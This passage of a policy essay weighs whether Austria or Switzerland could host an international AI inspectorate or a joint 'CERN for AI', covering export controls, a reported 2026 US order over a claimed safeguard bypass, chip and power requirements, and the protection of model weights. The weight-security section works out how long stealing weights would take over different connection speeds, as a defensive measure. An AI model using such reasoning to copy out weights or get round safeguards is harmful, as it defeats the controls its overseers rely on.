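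The type of chip matters as well as the number. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated run may not match exactly on other hardware. To check Chinese runs properly, the data centre might need chips from Huawei as well as Nvidia. It would then depend on the export policies of China and the United States, the two countries it was supposed to inspect.

### Foreign chips and foreign models

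A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Eighteen close partners were exempt from the national caps, but Austria, Switzerland and Singapore were not. The standard allowance for each such country was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, so the 9,600 chips in the example would have used almost a fifth of it. The rule also required licences for exporting the weights of the largest closed models, so an American company might have needed the US government's permission to send its model to Vienna for inspection.

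A country's neutrality did not affect its treatment under the rule. Neutral Ireland was on the list of 18, while NATO members Poland and Portugal were not. The caps were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule. The episode shows that a host's allowance can change with an American election.

In June 2026 the United States restricted the models themselves. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

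Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

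An 18-day interruption is short for most users, but the order would have severely hampered an inspectorate. Its inspectors would almost certainly have been foreigners, and they would have lost access to the models even inside Anthropic's San Francisco offices. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A similar order could shut out such evaluators when a suspected flaw makes their work most useful.

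Austria responded by trying to bring Anthropic to Europe. Alexander Pröll, who would present the plan for a UN centre four months later, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that Europe must not be cut off from major innovations. He proposed that they "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He did not explain how, and he admitted that people would doubt whether it was possible, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

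The letter was right about Europe's dependence, but a European office would not have solved it, because the order applied to Anthropic as an American company and covered foreigners wherever they were. The letter also fits poorly with Austria's later offer. A country that wants to host impartial evaluations of AI models would do better not to court one of the companies that make them, and Chinese diplomats are likely to notice if it does.

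A data centre on a host's soil may still be subject to a foreign government's laws. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value, and 56 percent by value among projects that mentioned AI. These figures are rough, because they come from public reports up to 2024 and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. Both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. An inspectorate should therefore run its own servers, or at least avoid an operator from any country it inspects.

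### Data embassies and guarantees of supply

A "data embassy" is a set of one state's servers located in another state, with legal protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia worries that an invasion or a cyberattack could destroy its government's records, so in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies in a data centre there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server room without permission. Luxembourg was a founding member of NATO, so a data embassy doesn't require a neutral host either.

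The idea could be useful inside a trusted data centre. The United States and China could each keep their companies' files on their own protected servers and release them only for a check that both had approved. A host that interfered would then violate the rights of a great power as well as those of an international organisation. That might deter a small state, though Harack and colleagues are right that no legal status can stop a host from taking a building by force.

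A data embassy would not reduce an inspectorate's dependence on its suppliers, which was the International Criminal Court's weak point under American sanctions. To protect the inspectorate, exporting countries would have to make their own commitments in its founding treaty. They could exempt its chips, spare parts and software updates from export controls, and guarantee inspectors of any nationality access to models. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and can't easily join a UN treaty, so its cooperation would need a separate arrangement.

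Governments would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason Washington gave in June 2026. The treaty could discourage them from using it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. If the United States withheld chips or access, the inspectorate would report that it could no longer confirm American compliance, much as the IAEA reported that it had lost track of Iran's uranium.

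The inspectorate could also buy its chips and plenty of spares at the start, as the IAEA did with its uranium. Chips age much faster than uranium, but a stock of them would keep the data centre running through a dispute of a year or two. After that, the data centre's supply would depend on whether the supplier still wanted the inspections. If the United States relied on the data centre to check Chinese training runs, it would lose those checks by cutting off the chips. The prospect of that loss would probably protect the inspectorate better than any promise from Austria or Switzerland.

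## What a joint AI laboratory would need from its host

A joint laboratory could need anything from about a thousand chips to several hundred thousand, because people use the name "CERN for AI" for at least four different projects. Austria or Switzerland could comfortably host the smaller ones. The host of the largest would have to supply as much power as a small nuclear reactor produces and guard something the world's best intelligence services would want to steal.

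### Four projects with one name

GCSP, a Geneva foundation for security policy, notes that people still disagree about whether a "CERN for AI" should train frontier models, build useful applications or do basic research. They also disagree about whether it should have a single site.

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich made the proposal that best suits a neutral state. In an article that Diplomatic Courier republished in June 2019, they called for Switzerland to host a politically neutral hub for basic AI research. Researchers from every region would study the risks of AI, help to develop norms and train younger colleagues. Fischer and Wenger gave no budget, list of members or security rules, but such a hub would mostly need offices, good universities nearby and a modest computer, much as IIASA did at Laxenburg.

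In 2024 Switzerland launched a different version of a joint laboratory, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), to give researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers. Data Science Africa lists partners including the Swiss foreign ministry, the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne, the Swiss national computing centre and a European network of AI laboratories. The partners share existing machines, so the network needs little new money and no more security than academic computing usually has.

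There seems to be no published count of the projects ICAIN has supported or the computing time it has provided, so its achievements are hard to judge. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports that a comparable Italian scheme, a hub that opened in Rome in June 2025, has given 130 African start-ups access to Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. Italy is in NATO, so a country evidently doesn't have to be neutral to share computing time.

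The third version is a European industrial project. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Europe develop trustworthy general-purpose models of its own. EU countries would found the institution with close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would work only on less sensitive projects.

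In the last version, the laboratory is the only place where the most dangerous research is allowed. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting AI systems into four levels of risk. Governments would leave the lowest level alone, license the second, allow developers to build and run the third ("very high-risk AI") only inside an international laboratory, and prohibit the highest until it could be made safe. A core group of states could start the scheme, but it would eventually have to cover every country. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American group that campaigns on AI risks, describes a similar facility for all frontier training, with an AI inspectorate supervising the release of its models.

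Other supporters of a single large project would start with a narrower membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, prefers a small coalition of companies and countries that would steadily grow.

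| Project | Members | Cost | Security | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral research hub | Researchers from all regions | No estimate | Not specified | Switzerland |
| ICAIN | Universities, research networks and the Swiss government | Mostly existing machines | Ordinary academic computing | A network launched from Switzerland |
| European project | EU states and close partners | €30–35 billion over three years | Tiered access | Undecided in 2025 |
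| Exclusive site | A core group at first, or the United States and its allies | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | Enough to stop the most capable states | Undecided, and possibly several sites |

### Europe's project without Switzerland

The EU has started a less ambitious project. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success, and on 30 July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models. It wants them to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports hoped-for funding of over €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026) points out in *Europe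 opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened and that the chips will still be American.

CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, says that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. It argues in *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business, that CERN is based on a treaty between governments, takes only public money and is independent of bodies such as the Commission. The criticism is fair, because seven data centres that depend on private investors are industrial policy, even if scientists may use them.

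Switzerland can't host a gigafactory. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026) allows only organisations established in an EU member state to do so. The consortium's leader must also be headquartered in the EU and under European control. Companies from other countries may take part or use the computers if their government has a cooperation agreement. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU (2025) strengthened the safeguards on partners from outside the programme, citing threats to the Union's security and autonomy.

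Switzerland was warned in 2025 that it might be excluded, when a European Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries and the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. The Swiss communications ministry said it was open to collaboration but had held no concrete discussions about taking part or hosting. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI research institute in Lugano, expected politics rather than science to decide the matter.

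Switzerland may still get access to the computers, and Petropoulos and colleagues would make it a founding member of their more ambitious institution. But its independence from the EU, which helps it look impartial to Washington and Beijing, is a handicap here. Austria's EU membership makes it eligible to host a gigafactory, but may also lead outsiders to doubt its neutrality on AI.

### One megawatt or 450

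A laboratory that trained its own frontier models would be far larger than a data centre for inspectors. Take the same chips and utilisation as in the inspection example, but do the whole run of 10^27 operations in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 320,000 chips

At 1.4 kW each, these chips would draw about 450 MW. The table shows how quickly the demands grow, again assuming $30,000 a chip:

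| Laboratory | Chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research hub | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $30 million |
| Large academic supercomputer | 10,000 | 14 MW | $300 million |
| Full run of 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | $1 billion |
| Full run of 10^27 operations in 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW | $9.6 billion |

Switzerland already operates a machine of the second size. Alps, its national supercomputer in Lugano, has a little over 10,000 chips comparable to those in the example. Swiss researchers used part of it to train Apertus, an open language model that they released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the size of the run:

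operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

The run in the example is about 160 times larger. Alps would need more than seven years to finish it, even if it did nothing else. Apertus is an achievement for a small country, but *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that many people still consider true independence in AI out of reach for Switzerland, despite the millions it has invested.

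Supplying the power would be difficult but not impossible. A demand of 450 MW is three times CERN's average and more than either of the two reactors at Switzerland's Beznau nuclear plant can produce. Over a full year at that level, the laboratory would use 3.9 terawatt-hours. That would add roughly 7 percent to Switzerland's annual electricity demand of about 57 terawatt-hours, or between 5 and 6 percent to Austria's of about 70.

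Both countries depend heavily on hydropower and tend to import electricity in winter, when their rivers carry less water. The laboratory could schedule its largest runs for the summer, but that would leave almost $10 billion worth of chips idle for the rest of the year. The laboratory would also need a strong grid connection and the consent of local people, who might reasonably ask why it should use as much electricity as a large city.

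Newer chips would reduce the power needed for a while. With the faster model from the inspection example, the same run would take about 130,000 chips and 260 MW. But a run ten times larger would then need 2,600 MW, nearly as much as the four Swiss reactors can produce together. Belfield, writing in 2024, thought a single run might require 5,000 MW by 2030. That is about three-quarters of Switzerland's average demand and would rule out both countries as hosts.

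A neutral state could still host the researchers and the governing council if the chips were somewhere with more electricity. The IAEA has its offices in Vienna and stores its uranium in Kazakhstan, and Brundage allows for a project spread over several sites. Norway or Finland would be a sensible place for the chips, but both are in NATO. The model weights would be kept with the chips, so the most sensitive part of the laboratory would no longer be in a neutral country.

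The host would also need permission to import the chips. The export rule that the United States announced and then dropped in 2025 would have allowed Switzerland and Austria the equivalent of about 50,000 chips each, less than a sixth of what the run requires.

### Guarding the weights

Researchers at RAND grade the protection of model weights on a scale from one to five. According to Belfield, a company at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are for resisting states. He wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached level 3. Some have probably improved since, but even companies with enormous budgets found level 3 difficult to reach. Belfield thinks a company aiming for the top levels may need help from its own country's intelligence agencies.

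Brundage would make level 5 security the laboratory's first task, before its members pooled what they knew about building stronger models, because otherwise the better model they produced might be stolen. He wrote that existing AI data centres were either large and insecure or small and secure, so the members would have to develop a new kind together. They would also need chips that protect a model while it is running, because the protected areas of the chips available when he wrote were too small for a full-sized model.

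Some useful protection is simple. A laboratory doesn't have to answer millions of customers, so it could have a very slow connection to the outside:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ speed of the outgoing connection

The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, amount to 16 trillion bits. A thief with an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 billion bits a second could copy them in under half an hour. At one million bits a second, the theft would take about six months, and someone would have a good chance of noticing.

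A slow connection would not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a storage drive. CERN can welcome thousands of visiting researchers because it has little worth stealing, but this laboratory would have to vet everyone who came near the weights. Swiss or Austrian authorities can check their own citizens' backgrounds. To vet an American or Chinese engineer, they would depend heavily on information from the engineer's government, which might itself be planning a theft.

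The inviolability and immunities in the usual headquarters agreement would make this harder. They protect inspectors from interference by the host, but they would also hinder the host's efforts to catch spies. The members could instead copy the arrangement for the uranium bank, in which the institution owns the material and the host is responsible for guarding it. They would have to trust the host much more than the IAEA needs to trust Austria.

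Someone also has to test the defences by trying to break in. Brundage suggests that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, could do this regularly if the US government were closely involved. He admits that government help could lead to capture by the national security establishment, or appear to. The problem is worse in a neutral country. Neither Austria nor Switzerland has an agency on the scale of the NSA, and if the NSA did the testing, Chinese members would suspect it of concealing some of the weaknesses it found. After the Crypto AG affair, a Swiss assurance would be unlikely to satisfy them. If Chinese experts tested the site as well, each side would learn how the other might break in.

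A small state could provide guards, reliable police and a well-designed building, and with help from friendly security services it might protect a laboratory that belonged to one group of allies. A laboratory shared by the United States and China would need to protect a frontier model from both, and a small state probably could not do that. In 1953 campaigners warned that CERN would make Geneva a target, and although they were wrong about a particle physics laboratory, the same warning would be much more reasonable for a joint AI laboratory.

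### Secrecy, talent and the race

CERN's members must publish their results, but AI researchers who found that a model could help design a new pathogen could not responsibly publish the details. Advocates answer that only some of the work needs to be secret. Petropoulos and colleagues would restrict the most sensitive work to full members and open the rest to outsiders. Brundage would keep the weights secret, tell the public who controls the models and who can change their behaviour, and let outside scientists study the models on site or through restricted connections. Chatham House adds that some research into how models work internally may not require the latest models.

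These replies are sensible, but they describe an institution quite unlike CERN, which attracted people partly because they were free to publish. A laboratory with security clearances and locked rooms would have to attract them in some other way.

A joint laboratory would have to attract researchers from companies, which pay the most and already have the chips and models. Chatham House warns that a public laboratory without the strongest models would depend on whatever companies chose to share, and that being behind might put off good researchers. Safety researchers who moved there would also be further from the systems that worry them most. Holger Hoos, a German computer scientist, hopes instead that the laboratory would be a "beacon" for talent. Chatham House also sees a chance for it to arrange access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do. The laboratory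 could also produce tests and auditing tools for general use, which companies have little commercial reason to make.

Those tasks would justify a research hub of modest size. The case for a public competitor to the leading companies is weaker. A commenter on Silicon Continent who claimed to have co-written a "CERN for AI" proposal said they had "definitely moved away" from the idea of competing directly with the frontier developers.

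Brundage avoids this problem by bringing the companies into the project. He thinks they might join to head off harsher regulation or nationalisation, to earn money or to influence the rules. He acknowledges good reasons for doubt, including the lack of trust between the United States and China. If the American companies joined, they would bring their own data centres, most of which are in the United States, so they would have little need for a site near Vienna.

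A joint laboratory might also speed up the race it was meant to calm. A new European competitor would add another organisation trying to catch up. Even the merged project that Brundage wants would probably advance faster once its members combined their chips and technical secrets, and he calls this the most dangerous step in his plan if they handle it carelessly. He argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could stop to make its models safe without being overtaken, unlike companies that are nearly level.

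That answer depends on the project staying ahead of its rivals. A project that included the United States and its allies but not China would give China a strong reason to speed up its own work. Cass-Beggs and colleagues address the problem more directly by proposing to ban the most dangerous work outside the laboratory. Enforcing that ban would require inspectors, so their laboratory could not do its job without something like an IAEA for AI.

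Military use would make hosting especially awkward for a neutral state. Brundage calls it one of the hardest parts of his plan and suggests that the members might allow defensive military work. CERN could keep its promise to do only civilian research because its accelerators had no obvious military use. A frontier model that can find flaws in software is useful to an army whatever its builders intended. If only one bloc had access to the model, the host would struggle to present the laboratory as neutral.

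### A distraction from binding limits?

Some campaigners who want governments to ban certain kinds of AI consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They argue that the world mainly lacks enforceable rules and the political will to adopt them, and that another research centre would provide neither. They add that governments would most likely build a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leaders, which would do little for safety. A laboratory that merged the work of rival companies might do more, but no government is close to requiring that. Chatham House has a milder concern that a focus on technical fixes could draw attention away from regulation and accountability, and that some harms appear only once people use a system in the real world.

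Advocates reply that a laboratory would complement regulation by developing the reliable tests that regulators need. The Future of Life Institute and Cass-Beggs and colleagues both combine a laboratory with an agency that monitors compliance, so in their plans the laboratory is part of the system for limiting AI.

The objection is therefore strongest against the European project. Its supporters mainly want Europe to be richer and less dependent on foreign technology. These are reasonable aims, but a government could spend €30 billion on them without restraining any dangerous model. The money would probably not have gone to an inspectorate anyway, since inspectors need far less. Diplomatic attention is scarcer than money, particularly in a small country. If Austrian or Swiss diplomats spent the next two years competing for data centres, they would have less time to persuade Washington and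 Beijing to accept inspections.
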